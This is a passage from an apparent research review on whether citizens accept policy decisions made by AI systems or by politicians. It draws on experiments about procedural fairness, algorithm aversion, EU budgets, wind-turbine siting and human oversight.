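| Referendum instead of expert administrators (religious symbols) | 312 travellers | 0.097 | 0.397 |
| Referendum instead of local council (begging) | 1,001 adults | 0.024 (not significant) | 0.416 |
| Class discussion before someone else decided (money) | 118 students | 0.015 (not significant) | 0.177 |
| Fair vote instead of one the organisers made the class repeat (money) | 210 students | 0.135 | 0.249 |

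Getting one's way had a statistically significant total effect on acceptance in all 27 main experiments, while the procedure had one in only seven. A referendum is probably the strongest procedural tool a government has, but it is rarely practical. Whether experts or elected representatives decided usually made little difference. That comparison is the most relevant to AI, because a cabinet that adopts an AI system's plan is much more like a government that follows its experts than one that holds a referendum.

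The experiments are limited as evidence about AI because all the ordinary arrangements they tested were ones that Swedes would recognise as normal. Esaiasson and colleagues conclude that a decent democratic authority has little to gain by improving its procedures, but this conclusion doesn't cover how much a government could lose by falling below the usual standard. In the classroom experiments, procedure mattered most when the organisers plainly cheated by making a class vote again after the organisers' preferred side had lost.

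Every participant also read in the invented scenarios that the media had debated the arguments for and against. None of them was reacting to a policy that had appeared without any public discussion, as the driver's toll did.

### A vote, a discussion, or neither

An earlier classroom experiment compared decisions made with and without discussion. Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam (2012), in *The effects of direct voting and deliberation on legitimacy beliefs*, gave 12 school classes (215 students) about $15 per student to donate or keep. In half the classes the students decided by secret ballot, and in the other half their teacher decided. Half the classes in each group first discussed the choice for around 20 minutes, and the rest did not. The students then rated how fair the process had been, from 1 to 7.

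Classes that voted gave average ratings of about 6, with or without a discussion. The average was 4.8 when the teacher decided after a discussion and 3.6 when the teacher decided without one. So discussion added more than a point when students had no vote, even though the teacher was free to ignore what they said. Students rated the process as fairer mainly because they felt they had influenced it, not because they thought the discussion had led to a better decision. That fits Lind and Tyler's account better than the argument that deliberation is legitimate because it improves decisions.

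People can rate a process as fairer without becoming more willing to accept its result. The 2016 article includes a comparison of 118 students that, judging by the numbers, comes from the same classes. Discussion before the teacher's decision made the process seem fairer to them but had almost no effect on their willingness to accept the decision. Each version had only three classes, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, if the pattern holds for adults, a consultation on the toll might lead its opponents to call the process fair without reducing their resistance.

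### Paying for a say

Arnesen, in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, reached a similar result with two survey experiments on the general population. In one design, the choice was between raffling a substantial sum to one of the participants and giving it to charity. Some participants were told that they would "have a say". The researchers then told each participant an outcome, which they had picked at random, and asked how acceptable it was. People who got the outcome they wanted found it much more acceptable, while having influence generally made no difference. Arnesen takes this as support for "stealth democracy", the idea that citizens would rather have as little to do with political decisions as possible. However, participants who were told they had a say may not have felt that they had one, since one voice among so many changes very little.

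Engel's tax experiment avoids that problem, because participants had to spend their own money to have votes decide where their tax went. *Outcomes or participation?* (Engel, Mittone and Morreale, 2023), the full account, reports that the 98 participants each owed 30 of the 100 units they had earned and knew that nobody would check. The possible recipients ranged from the Red Cross and the local hospital, which almost everyone found acceptable, to the army and the tax authority, which few did.

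When a random draw picked the recipient, participants paid 4.3 of the 30 units on average. They paid 8.2 when the most popular recipient took everything and 11.5 when each recipient got a share in proportion to its support. They were willing to give up between four and five units to avoid the random draw.

Participants offered more to have votes decide when they expected to like the result. Each participant had named the three recipients she thought would be most popular, and she offered about 1.4 units more for each of the three that she found acceptable herself. On the same estimates, someone who found none of the three acceptable would offer only about one unit, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is the evidence for Engel's view that participants wanted a say mostly to get the results they preferred.

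The paper also reports a smaller effect of participation for its own sake, since the voting rules raised tax payments by the same amount after controlling for those expectations. That check is weak because every participant said what she would pay under all four rules, so controlling for a fixed fact about her could not have changed the average difference between the rules. Better evidence is that the voting rules raised payments by about as much among people who found few recipients acceptable as among those who found many, though with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed a difference. There was also no sign that having a say makes up for disliking the result, since participants who accepted fewer of the recipients paid less and more influence did not close the gap.

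Outside the laboratory, opponents of a government can react even worse. *Participation, legitimacy and fiscal capacity in weak states* studied participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend public money. Taking part lastingly improved people's view of the government's legitimacy, but overall it did not lead them to pay more tax. It had a large positive effect on tax payment among supporters of the governing party and a negative effect among supporters of other parties.

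### The case for procedure

Defenders of procedural fairness theory can point out that perceived fairness was strongly associated with acceptance in all the Swedish experiments. In the survey on begging, its coefficient was 0.467, compared with 0.295 for the direct effect of getting one's way. If the driver believed the process was fair, she might well accept the toll.

A government controls the procedure but not what people think of it. Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson found that politicians gain more acceptance by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion, but only when people believe they were listened to. People who dislike the decision are the hardest to convince that politicians paid attention to them. Esaiasson and colleagues concede that acceptance may also partly cause perceptions of fairness, because someone who has come to terms with a decision may then describe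 the process more kindly.

Procedure matters more for people's opinions of those in charge. In *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, Magalhães and Abril adapted the Swedish design for 939 people in Portugal shortly before the 2017 local elections. An imagined mayor always chose to make public buildings accessible to disabled people rather than restore neglected historic buildings. Some participants read that the mayor had first let citizens speak at an assembly, and others that the mayor had decided in a closed meeting. Further versions varied whether the mayor consulted independent experts or only party colleagues, and whether the mayor published the documents before the decision or released them afterwards on request.

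In this study, procedure mattered more than outcome. On a standardised scale, letting citizens speak raised satisfaction with the mayor's office by 0.42 and publishing the documents raised it by 0.48, compared with 0.20 for getting the preferred project. This does not contradict the Swedish results. Both projects were good for the town, so people lost little if their preferred one was not chosen, and the bad procedures were clearly bad. The researchers also recruited the sample through social networks and e-mail. Still, a minister who adopts an AI system's plan in secret should probably worry more about her own standing than about the plan's.

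Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, argue that losers' reactions to a participatory process should be compared with losers' reactions when elected representatives decide as usual. They reject comparing losers with winners because no procedure leaves both equally content. Across 12 experiments in the Netherlands and Sweden, with 5,352 participants, people rated participatory processes as fairer than representative ones even when the outcome went against them. Some of the issues were divisive. The first experiment, for example, used a film about a plan to house 150 Syrian refugees in the participant's own municipality.

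These experiments measured perceived fairness, and they agree with the Swedish finding that referendums seem fairer. They show that losers notice how a government decides, but not whether a fairer procedure makes them more willing to accept the result. Citizens' assemblies, which have their own experimental literature, rely on the hope that it does. So does an AI system that researchers built to raise losers' consent by showing people the experiences behind one another's views.

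A good outcome may not make up for an unfair process. Rasmussen and Reher (2022) ran survey experiments in Britain, the United States and Germany about governments consulting interest groups. Consultation raised perceived legitimacy less when some kinds of group took part much more than others. Adopting a policy that matched the views of the under-represented groups did not make up the loss. If a ministry asked only motoring organisations how its AI system should weigh journey times, adopting a plan that cyclists liked might not convince people that it had decided properly.

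Studies of single decisions may also miss some of the effect of fair procedures. Such procedures could build trust slowly, as Esaiasson and colleagues accept, and a government may draw on that trust when it needs people to accept something painful. Kern and colleagues tested the reverse case, in which people keep losing. They asked 2,146 people in Ireland to vote in three imaginary referendums, on divorce, the voting age and a constitutional article about women's life in the home. After each vote they told participants, at random, that the majority had agreed or disagreed with them.

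People who lost the first vote rated its result 1.79 points less acceptable, on a seven-point scale, than people who won it. Acceptance and the perceived fairness of the process fell further with each loss, although the procedure stayed the same. Trust in politics and satisfaction with democracy fell only among people who had lost all three votes. That drop was small, but the votes were imaginary and took place within a few minutes.

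A particular danger of AI-recommended policy is that the same people may keep losing. Parties alternate in power, and coalitions trade one issue for another, so most groups win something eventually. An AI system that applies the same weights to every decision could disappoint the same people every time, with no election to change the weights.

### After the decision

A government that consulted no one before a decision can still treat people well afterwards. *Det är inte över förrän det är över* ("It's not over until it's over"; de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson, 2023) reports two experiments on the closure of an imaginary school, Alléskolan. In one, 2,911 people were asked to react as members of the public. In the other, 3,704 people were asked to imagine that their own children went there.

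The researchers varied whether officials told the parents directly, whether they explained the expected benefits, such as better teaching, and whether parents could help decide how to carry out the closure. All three made the imagined parents more accepting. The parents also liked officials to consult them before deciding, but the later steps helped whether or not officials had done so. Explaining a decision and sharing control over its details can therefore increase acceptance even when nobody deliberated on the decision itself.

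In the toll case, a minister could write to the affected drivers, explain what the AI system predicted and why she accepted its priorities, and let residents choose the hours or the exemptions. de Fine Licht and colleagues also discuss compensation, such as keeping a meeting place open in a village that loses its school. They note that Swedish municipalities often do the opposite, by pointing to earlier investigations or insisting that the process is over. The minister would make the same mistake if she told drivers that the model had already compared the alternatives.

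The experiments did not test appeal or independent review. These might matter more for AI than explanations do, because an explanation requires losers to trust the government's account, whereas a review lets someone else check it. They might also backfire if people found that reviewers almost never changed anything.

### Winners, losers and the cost of skipping deliberation

To a government in a hurry, the Swedish results seem to justify skipping deliberation. In the begging survey, holding a referendum raised average acceptance by 0.024, while getting the result one wanted raised it by 0.416. By that measure, a policy that gave six more people in every hundred the result they wanted would raise acceptance as much as a referendum. If an AI system can find a toll that fewer drivers dislike, its search may be more useful to the government than months of public meetings.

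That reasoning works best for winners, most of whom would have accepted the policy anyway, but every policy also has losers. If 40% of drivers oppose the toll, deliberation would probably persuade few of them to accept it. But skipping deliberation could still make them think less of the process, the minister and, if they keep losing, the political system.

It also assumes that people know whether they have won. Participants in these experiments chose between two simple options and could see at once which side had won. With a plan that combines speed limits, bus routes, tolls and road repairs, many drivers will not know for years whether it helped them. If people rely on the process when they cannot assess the result, procedure may matter more for such a plan than it did in the experiments on begging and religious symbols.

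Small effects of procedure on acceptance also do not settle what a government owes the people it overrules. Lafont argued that citizens are entitled to reasons because the law coerces them. A driver who hears the reasons for the toll, rejects them and resents the toll as much as before has still received something she was entitled to, though her rating of the decision would not reflect it.

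## Algorithm aversion in public administration

The Swedish participants who judged decisions on begging and religious symbols read only about decisions made by people, through referendums, councils and expert administrators. A government that uses an AI system has an extra problem, because some people think worse of a decision when they learn that software made it. Most research on this reaction concerns decisions about individuals, such as visas, welfare payments and bail. It is the best evidence on why people distrust AI in government, but only indirect evidence on how they would judge a policy such as a toll.

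### Aversion and appreciation

Algorithm aversion is the preference for a human decision over an algorithm's equally good or better one. Its opposite, algorithm appreciation, is trusting a judgement more because an algorithm made it.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. They paid participants for accurate forecasts of, for example, how well students would do in a business degree, and let them rely on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. The model was more accurate, but participants who had seen its forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't.

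Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found algorithm appreciation. People guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph, for example, moved their guess further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

The kind of task explains part of the difference. Noah Castelo and colleagues found that people were especially reluctant to leave subjective tasks, such as choosing clothes or writing a poem, to an algorithm, because they thought it lacked human feeling (recounted in Hemesath and Tepe 2025, *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*). People were more willing to hand over tasks that seemed to be about numbers. The poem example dates from 2019, before people commonly used chatbots to write poems.

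*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 287 comparisons between an AI and a human doing the same task, drawn from 136 studies with 119,358 participants. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to the AI, by 0.15 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, if one person rated the AI and another rated the human, the AI would get the higher rating about 46% of the time instead of 50%. Results varied widely, and the middle half of the comparisons ranged from 0.43 standard deviations against the AI to 0.26 in its favour.

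Acceptance also rose by about 0.02 a year. At that rate the gap would close in seven or eight years, but a trend across different studies can't show whether people got used to AI or researchers tested better systems.

Some of the gap may reflect an expectation that the human will do better, rather than aversion to AI. In 266 of the 287 comparisons, participants had no particular reason to think the AI was more capable than the human. Where people did see the AI as more capable, acceptance was 0.475 standard deviations higher, the largest effect Li and colleagues found for any feature of AI. People were also more willing to accept AI that gives advice than AI that acts by itself, and less willing to accept AI for moral judgements or tasks that use private data. Only seven of the comparisons came from a real-world setting.

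In a second meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Xin Qin and colleagues drew on more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants and concluded that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and the task does not require attention to the individual. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* cites forecasting a product's sales as a task that meets both conditions. Diagnosing skin cancer does not meet the second, however accurate the AI is, because patients want someone to consider their particular case.

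People on opposite sides of a decision may disagree about whether it is personal. In MIT Sloan's example, a recruiter sees sorting CVs as an impersonal chore, while the applicants think their careers deserve a proper reading. A housing official and a claimant about to lose her flat could disagree in the same way.

### Visas, parking permits, tax and bail

In December 2019, Horvath, James and colleagues showed 2,143 people in Britain pairs of AI systems for processing applications and asked which of each pair they preferred (*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, 2023). The systems differed at random in accuracy, cost and other features. All participants judged systems for work visas. Some then judged systems for granting parking permits based on where people live, a decision that leaves officials little discretion. The rest judged systems for granting permits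 based on need and caring responsibilities, which leaves officials a lot.

The table shows how much each change altered the chance that people chose a system, in percentage points.

| Change to the system | Work visas | Parking permits, little discretion | Parking permits, wide discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is right 99% of the time, not 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Each application costs £100, not £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
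| Applicants cannot appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Nobody outside can find out how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Official makes 75% of the decision, not none of it | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Accuracy and the right to appeal both mattered a great deal. For permits that involved wide discretion, removing the right to appeal reduced support for a system about as much as raising its accuracy from 80% to 99% increased it. Human involvement mattered little, and it did not make people more forgiving of an inaccurate or opaque system. For need-based permits, people preferred officials to make no more than a quarter of the decision. They may have suspected that officials with wide discretion would favour some applicants, although the study didn't test this.

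Every option included AI, so the experiment can't show how many people would have chosen a system without it. It is also hard to picture an official making "75%" of a decision, which may partly explain why that feature had so little effect.

An AI system can raise trust in government and still leave people feeling that they have lost control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analysed the answers of 1,198 people in the United Kingdom who each read three short descriptions, about tax administration, welfare claims and bail risk assessments. Some versions described how officials do the work now, and others described AI doing it, with practical benefits. The rest added one drawback to those benefits: the government could no longer manage without the AI, people could not properly challenge its decisions, or outsiders could not tell how it reached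 them.

On seven-point scales, reading about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also raised people's sense that they were losing control over government decisions from 4.14 to 4.50. When the text mentioned any of the drawbacks, trust fell below its level for human officials, and the sense of lost control rose to about 5.4. Between 66% and 71% of those readers wanted the state to use less AI.

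Wuttke and colleagues fear a "failure by success", in which efficient AI wins trust, governments come to depend on it, and the public notices the drawbacks too late. The experiment shows how people react when someone points out the drawbacks, not whether this sequence happens. No version pointed out the failings of human officials in the same way, and participants who had just read about lost files and prejudiced caseworkers might have judged the AI more favorably.

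Officials may overestimate how far safeguards reassure the public. Hillo, Vento and Erkkila (2025), in *Algorithmic governance*, ran survey experiments on automated decisions in Finnish child protection with 842 top-level administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens. They varied whether the algorithm was transparent and whether a human had discretion over the decision. Both features increased perceived legitimacy, but more among administrators, who have their own reasons to value discretion because using it is a large part of their job. A ministry that tests its safeguards on its own staff will probably overestimate their effect on the public.

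### Getting used to AI, and reading about it

Some technology experts expect people to accept AI in government once they have had enough experience with it. In 2023, researchers tested this with about 1,500 American workers who completed all three rounds of a study on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. Workers were given one of two tasks, which paid $3 and $1. The researchers told some workers that an algorithm had chosen their task and others that a named staff member had, but they actually assigned the tasks at random.

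Workers who thought an algorithm had assigned their task were less satisfied and put in less effort. Several days later, a seemingly unrelated survey from a different employer asked them whether governments should use algorithms to make decisions on matters such as parole, food stamps and street lighting. Their answers were much the same as those of the other workers, whether or not they had been given the better-paid task. Likewise, someone who has good experiences with the tax office's chatbot may see no connection between those experiences and whether AI should set taxes.

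The workers' job was to rate comments by experts, and the researchers varied whether the comments were about fashion or AI. Days later, workers who had read mostly hopeful comments about AI were slightly more in favour of using it in public policy than those who had read about fashion. People changed their views even when the comments contradicted their earlier beliefs.

Performance statistics may persuade fewer people. Hemesath and Tepe showed 1,692 German adults the results of an imaginary satisfaction survey about two parking permit services. One service had 348 satisfied applicants and 98 dissatisfied ones, and the other had 202 and 41. The second service had a higher satisfaction rate, 83% against 78%, but participants had to work out the proportions to see this. Some versions compared two municipalities, and others compared a service run by clerks with one run by AI.

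With the neutral labels, people's attitudes to AI did not affect their answers. With the AI label, people were about 20 percentage points more likely to pick the right answer if it strongly suited their attitude to AI, and more than 20 points less likely if it strongly went against it. A second study, of 2,464 people, found a similar bias in answers about the safety of self-driving cars. When the questions were about predicting which prisoners would reoffend, people did worse if the figures were unwelcome but no better if they were welcome. Views on whether the state should regulate AI had a weaker and less consistent effect.

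Only 52% answered the parking question correctly, barely better than guessing. People who can't interpret a table may fall back on what they already believe, so giving them plain percentages might reduce bias. Still, a ministry that publishes its AI system's track record should expect sceptics to read it differently from enthusiasts.

### What people expect from AI in government

In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked people in its member countries how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve each of six good results, such as cheaper services and fair treatment. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (OECD, 2026) reports that 35% were not confident about any of the six, and 22% were confident about five or six.

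People expected more from the results than from the process. On average, 43% were confident that AI would make services fit individual needs better, and 42% that it would cut costs. Only 35% expected fair treatment, 34% openness about how agencies use AI, and 32% proper protection of personal data. Humans keeping the final say in critical areas seemed likely to 37% and unlikely to 36%.

Scepticism was highest among older and less educated people. Of those under 30, 24% had no confidence in any of the six results, compared with 41% of those aged 50 and over. People who trusted their government tended to be more positive about its use of AI, but countries with high trust were not more positive than others. Norway and Estonia, where public services are highly digital, were among the countries where more than 40% of people had little confidence.

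The survey question was about how agencies could use AI in the future, and up to a quarter of respondents gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know, so many of these views are probably not firm. The strongest predictor of optimism was confidence that the government would regulate new technologies properly. That is only a correlation, but it suggests that people's opinion of AI in government depends a lot on their opinion of the government.

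### Which objections better AI would remove

Better AI should help most with doubts about accuracy. The British participants strongly preferred accurate systems, and perceived capability had the largest effect in Li and colleagues' results. But people have to notice the improvement, and some may not want to. The improvement may also matter less when people judge a single system in its setting than when they compare two. Wenzelburger, König and colleagues found that acceptance of a public-sector algorithm depended much more on how important people thought the problem was, and whether they trusted the organisation using the algorithm, than on its actual performance.

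The sense of losing control would probably persist even if AI improved, and it might get worse. In Britain, even a favourable description of AI increased it. An excellent system also gives a ministry a good reason to let its specialists go, and then nobody is left who could take the work back. People are therefore right to worry about becoming dependent on the system.

Another worry is that nobody will answer for errors. Dutch authorities, relying partly on a fraud-detection algorithm, wrongly accused 26,000 families of childcare benefits fraud. According to the OECD, the algorithm disproportionately targeted families with dual nationality or a migrant background. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. In Britain, prosecutors wrongly charged hundreds of sub-postmasters with crimes because faulty accounting software, which was not AI, showed money missing from their branches. A more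 accurate system would make fewer such errors, but each remaining victim might find it harder to be believed.

Better AI might partly address the complaint that machines do not consider people's circumstances. Older scoring systems could use only the information entered on a form, but a language model can read a letter about a sick child and ask a sensible question. In German experiments on public decisions, explanations that addressed the person's own case made automated decisions seem fairer, and people sometimes rated them as highly as human decisions. But if a hearing matters as a sign of respect, as Lind and Tyler thought, a claimant who knows that no official has read her letter may still feel slighted, even if the software took all of it into account.

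Prior attitudes are the hardest factor for engineers to change. So far they seem to depend more on feelings about AI and trust in institutions than on party politics. Hemesath and Tepe note that, in earlier research, people's ideological position explained little of their preferences on regulating AI. That could change if parties take sides on the issue.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that if AI systems were truly aligned with the public good, their decisions would need less oversight, and that researchers might examine an AI system's reasoning more deeply than anyone can examine an official's. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues instead that accuracy is necessary but insufficient, because administrative law also requires agencies to give reasons, allow public participation and submit to review.

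The optimistic argument is strongest for applying a rule such as an income limit, where a system's good record is a sound reason to check it less often. Someone still has to check enough to know that the record is good. The argument is much weaker for setting the limit, because people disagree about what the public good is.

### What transparency, discretion and appeals can replace

Deliberation lets people object before a decision and makes the decision-makers hear the objection. Governments that skip deliberation usually replace parts of it with some mixture of transparency, human discretion and a right to contest the decision.

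Transparency gives outsiders information they can use to object. A journalist who learns that a fraud-detection system counts dual nationality as a warning sign can ask why, but publishing the information doesn't oblige anyone to reply. Transparency's measured effect on acceptance is also modest. In Li and colleagues' results, knowing what data the AI uses raised acceptance by 0.14, just short of statistical significance. Knowing how the AI works had no clear effect, though only seven comparisons tested that. Few citizens will ever read the documentation, so transparency is probably most useful to the small number who do and can warn everyone else.

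Human discretion allows for cases that a system's designers did not foresee, such as a claimant who missed the deadline because she was in hospital. In a follow-up to their first paper, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This is encouraging, but if slight control is enough to win acceptance, a government could raise perceived legitimacy by letting officials adjust decisions in ways that change almost nothing.

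Discretion can also bring back the prejudices that automation was supposed to reduce. In an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), Dutch citizens acting as decision-makers followed advice more readily when it matched group stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not appear among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. The scandal may have made them more cautious, in which case training and publicity could make discretion safer.

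A right to contest comes closest to a real exchange of reasons, since someone has to consider the claimant's argument and reply. It had a larger effect than transparency or human involvement in all three of the British permit experiments. But it puts the work of finding and challenging errors on the person who has been wronged. The University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers* raises this worry about Finland, where the tax administration and the social insurance institution already automate decisions. Claimants who are ill or don't speak the language well are the least likely to notice an error and pursue it. An agency could do some of this work itself by checking a random sample of decisions, including unchallenged ones.

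All three safeguards operate after someone has written the rules. They can largely make up for the lack of a public debate about one claimant's case, since nobody would have held one anyway, but they are a poor replacement for a debate about the rules.

### From a permit to a toll

The strongest finding from the permit experiments, that people wanted an algorithm that was right 99% of the time, is the one that applies least to policies. A minister can say that the traffic forecasts behind a toll were accurate, but not that the toll is 99% correct. Drivers can appeal only against individual charges, such as one for a day when the car was in the garage.

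Some objections should be weaker for a toll, because it applies the same rule to everyone and few people will expect it to reflect their personal circumstances, beyond perhaps an exemption for disabled drivers. Before their task, the American workers generally opposed letting algorithms make government decisions, but they were more open to it for decisions about groups than about individuals, and for giving help than for imposing penalties. This suggests a toll would get a mixed reception, because it covers a whole population but takes money from people.

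The feeling of lost control probably carries over in full. One question in the British survey was whether the country was losing control over the important decisions of government, and a national road plan fits that description better than a tax return. Prior attitudes should matter at least as much, since the effects of a toll are harder to measure than satisfaction with a parking office, so people have more room to see what they expect.

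Predictions about how people will react to policies recommended by AI rest on limited evidence from related areas. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI and counted only 21 on public administration. Experiments in which an AI system sets a general policy, alone or with politicians, test these reactions more directly. Research on individual cases gives a cabinet one reason to keep the AI in an advisory role, since people accept advice from AI more easily than action by it. Whether that helps with a policy such as a road toll depends on whether drivers believe that ministers made the decision.

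## Experiments on AI setting policy alone or with politicians

Few researchers have asked people to judge an AI system's choice of policy for a whole society. The closest test took place in Germany in April 2019, when 572 people read about 250 words on how the European Union divides up its annual budget. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending, so everyone judged the same budget. Only the closing paragraph differed. One group read that EU politicians decide the budget, as they do now, another that an AI system would decide it alone, and the rest that an AI system would suggest the budget and EU politicians would then pass it.

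### An EU budget with "optimal results"

The researchers described AI with the phrase "all available data being used to deliver optimal results" to echo the popular belief that more data produce answers beyond human ability. They did not say what the system was supposed to optimise. EU money goes to farmers, poorer regions, research and much else, and no division of it is best for all of them, so participants had to imagine the goals themselves or not think about them.

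Participants rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The statements on input legitimacy were about whether people like them could voice opinions and influence the process, and whether all citizens could take part. Those on throughput legitimacy were about whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. Output legitimacy had two parts: whether the process would achieve goals such as better transport links and environmental protection, and whether participants accepted the decision, agreed with it and were satisfied with it. The second part is slightly more demanding than decision acceptance.

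AI alone scored lower than politicians on all four measures, by 0.49 points on input, 0.35 on throughput, 0.22 on achieving goals and 0.35 on acceptance. The hybrid arrangement scored lower than politicians only on input, by 0.26 points. The researchers had expected AI alone to beat politicians on achieving goals and acceptance, since people often think of algorithms as objective, but it did worse on both. Because the budget was the same, the drop in acceptance must come from what people thought of how it was made.

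That drop is about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the Swedish railway travellers, the gain from a referendum was roughly as large, and the gain from getting one's way was more than four times as large. This comparison is rough because the measures and samples differ.

Input scores were low for every type of decision-maker. Politicians scored only 1.90 out of 5, so participants already thought citizens had very little say over the EU budget, and they thought AI would give citizens even less.

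The politicians' approval made a large difference in the hybrid arrangement. Participants considered this arrangement about as fair as the politicians' process, even though they rated it almost as automated as AI alone (4.16 against 4.52 out of 5, with politicians alone at 2.11). They had no way of knowing whether the politicians would ever change the AI system's budget. A minister's approval adds little normative legitimacy if she could not realistically have refused, but this result suggests that it can still add a good deal of perceived legitimacy.

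The experiment may understate how much people dislike AI deciding alone. Participants in the AI-only group still rated the politicians' role at 2.63 out of 5, perhaps because they assumed someone could overrule the system. The sample was also unusual, since it consisted of unpaid volunteers from a research panel, 59% of whom had a university-level education.

### Wind turbines: an AI system or a citizens' council

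German law requires the country to set aside 2% of its land for wind power by 2032, about four times the share in use when the law passed. Residents often oppose particular sites, and lawsuits can stall projects for years. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) adapted the budget experiment to this problem, surveying 1,205 people in July and August 2022 with quotas for age, gender and education.

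In the hybrid version, an AI system proposed sites using technical and geographical data, along with information on the local population and its acceptance of wind power. The sites then needed the regional authority's approval. In the human version, a citizens' council chose the sites through deliberation, and the same authority approved them. The experiment is therefore especially relevant to whether people miss deliberation when it is absent.

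The council scored 0.23 points higher on input legitimacy, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The team detected no difference on the other three measures. The table compares AI with the human arrangement in both experiments, in points on the five-point scale.

| What participants rated | EU budget, AI alone | EU budget, hybrid | Wind turbines, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' influence (input) | −0.49 | −0.26 | −0.23 |
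| Fairness of the process (throughput) | −0.35 | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Achieving the goals (output) | −0.22 | −0.08 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Accepting the decision (output) | −0.35 | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.06 (not significant) |

The wind study was large enough to rule out big differences. Based on its margins of error, the council's advantage is probably at most about 0.1 points on fairness and 0.17 on acceptance.

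Opinions of wind power mattered much more than who chose the sites. Each extra point of support for wind power was associated with 0.88 points more acceptance of the decision and 0.48 points more perceived fairness. This fits the Swedish finding that people judge both a decision and the process behind it largely by whether they like the result. Trust in AI was also associated with acceptance and perceived fairness, more strongly when AI had proposed the sites.

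The small gap between AI and the council is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, participants may not have seen the arrangements as very different. They rated the role of technology at about 3.6 out of 5 in the AI version and 3.2 in the council version, a much smaller contrast than in the budget experiment. Second, the versions differed both in whether AI took part and in whether citizens deliberated, so either difference could explain the gap on input. Lünich and colleagues also point out that German planners do not routinely use citizens' councils, and that AI might have done better against an ordinary planning process.

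The result on input is also relevant to the oracle that predicts an assembly's vote. The AI system in the wind study used residents' views as data, without asking residents to discuss anything. Participants rated citizens' influence at 2.8 out of 5 under the AI system and 3.0 under the council. They apparently saw a small difference between officials knowing what residents think and residents having a say.

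The researchers also tested whether a sense of emergency makes people more willing to accept AI. Half the participants read a quotation from Robert Habeck, then the economics minister, describing energy as a weapon in an economic conflict. The quotation had no significant effect on any of the ratings, whether AI or the council had chosen the sites. The test was weak because Russia had invaded Ukraine five months earlier, and even participants who did not see the quotation thought national security played a part in the decision.

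### How much weight AI should have, and on what

Both experiments offered participants a fixed arrangement. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and colleagues, 2024) instead reports three studies in the United Kingdom on how much weight people wanted AI to have in a decision compared with politicians, experts and citizens. Participants wanted AI to have considerably less weight than any of these groups, and preferred it to advise them rather than decide by itself.

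Participants thought AI contributed less to legitimacy than the human decision-makers did. They thought AI, like experts, contributed mostly by improving results, and less by giving citizens influence or improving the process. This helps explain why the hybrid arrangements did well on everything except input. If people see AI as a kind of expert, they can value its advice while thinking it does nothing to represent them.

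Haesevoets and colleagues also found that people considered AI more suitable for decisions with little ideological content. This could be a problem for an AI-recommended toll, because opponents may see the toll as ideological even if the government presents it as technical.

The importance of a decision matters too. In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin (2022) recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk to each rate 30 short descriptions of government decisions. Of the participants, 294 judged decisions by a computer program and 305 judged decisions by people. They used a slider, scored from −100 to +100, to show how far they agreed with the statement "This decision is legitimate".

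The decisions were about which potholes to repair, how to divide money between schools, which neighbourhoods police should patrol, which health services a patient should receive, and whom to release from prison early. The first three are closer to policy than to rulings on individual cases. On average, the computer program scored 2 for potholes, −5 for police patrols, −8 for school funding, −11 for health services and −13 for parole.

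Waldman and Martin conclude that algorithms seem less legitimate as decisions become more important. But human decisions lost legitimacy similarly. Decisions about school funding scored 7 points lower than decisions about potholes when humans made them and 10 points lower when the algorithm did. For health services, the drops were 12 and 13 points. Some of the effect therefore comes from people judging important decisions more strictly, whether a human or an algorithm makes them.

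The descriptions also gave an error rate of between 10% and 50%. For every extra 10 percentage points, the program lost about 11 points and human decision-makers lost about 15, so participants penalized human errors more. An error rate makes more sense for pothole repairs than for school funding, though, because people disagree about which schools should get the money.

Human oversight also made a large difference. The program scored −26 when the government neither told citizens about it nor supervised it, −4 when citizens were notified, and +9 when the organisation hired a professional to oversee the decision. Human decision-makers without a program scored −9. Oversight helped much more with police patrols, health services and parole than with potholes, and once a person oversaw the program, the importance of the decision no longer made a significant difference.

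The descriptions gave the same error rates with or without an overseer. Some participants may have assumed that the overseer would correct errors in the future, but this was not in the descriptions. As with the EU budget, involving a person raised perceived legitimacy without any evidence that the person improved the decision.

### Polls on AI and politicians

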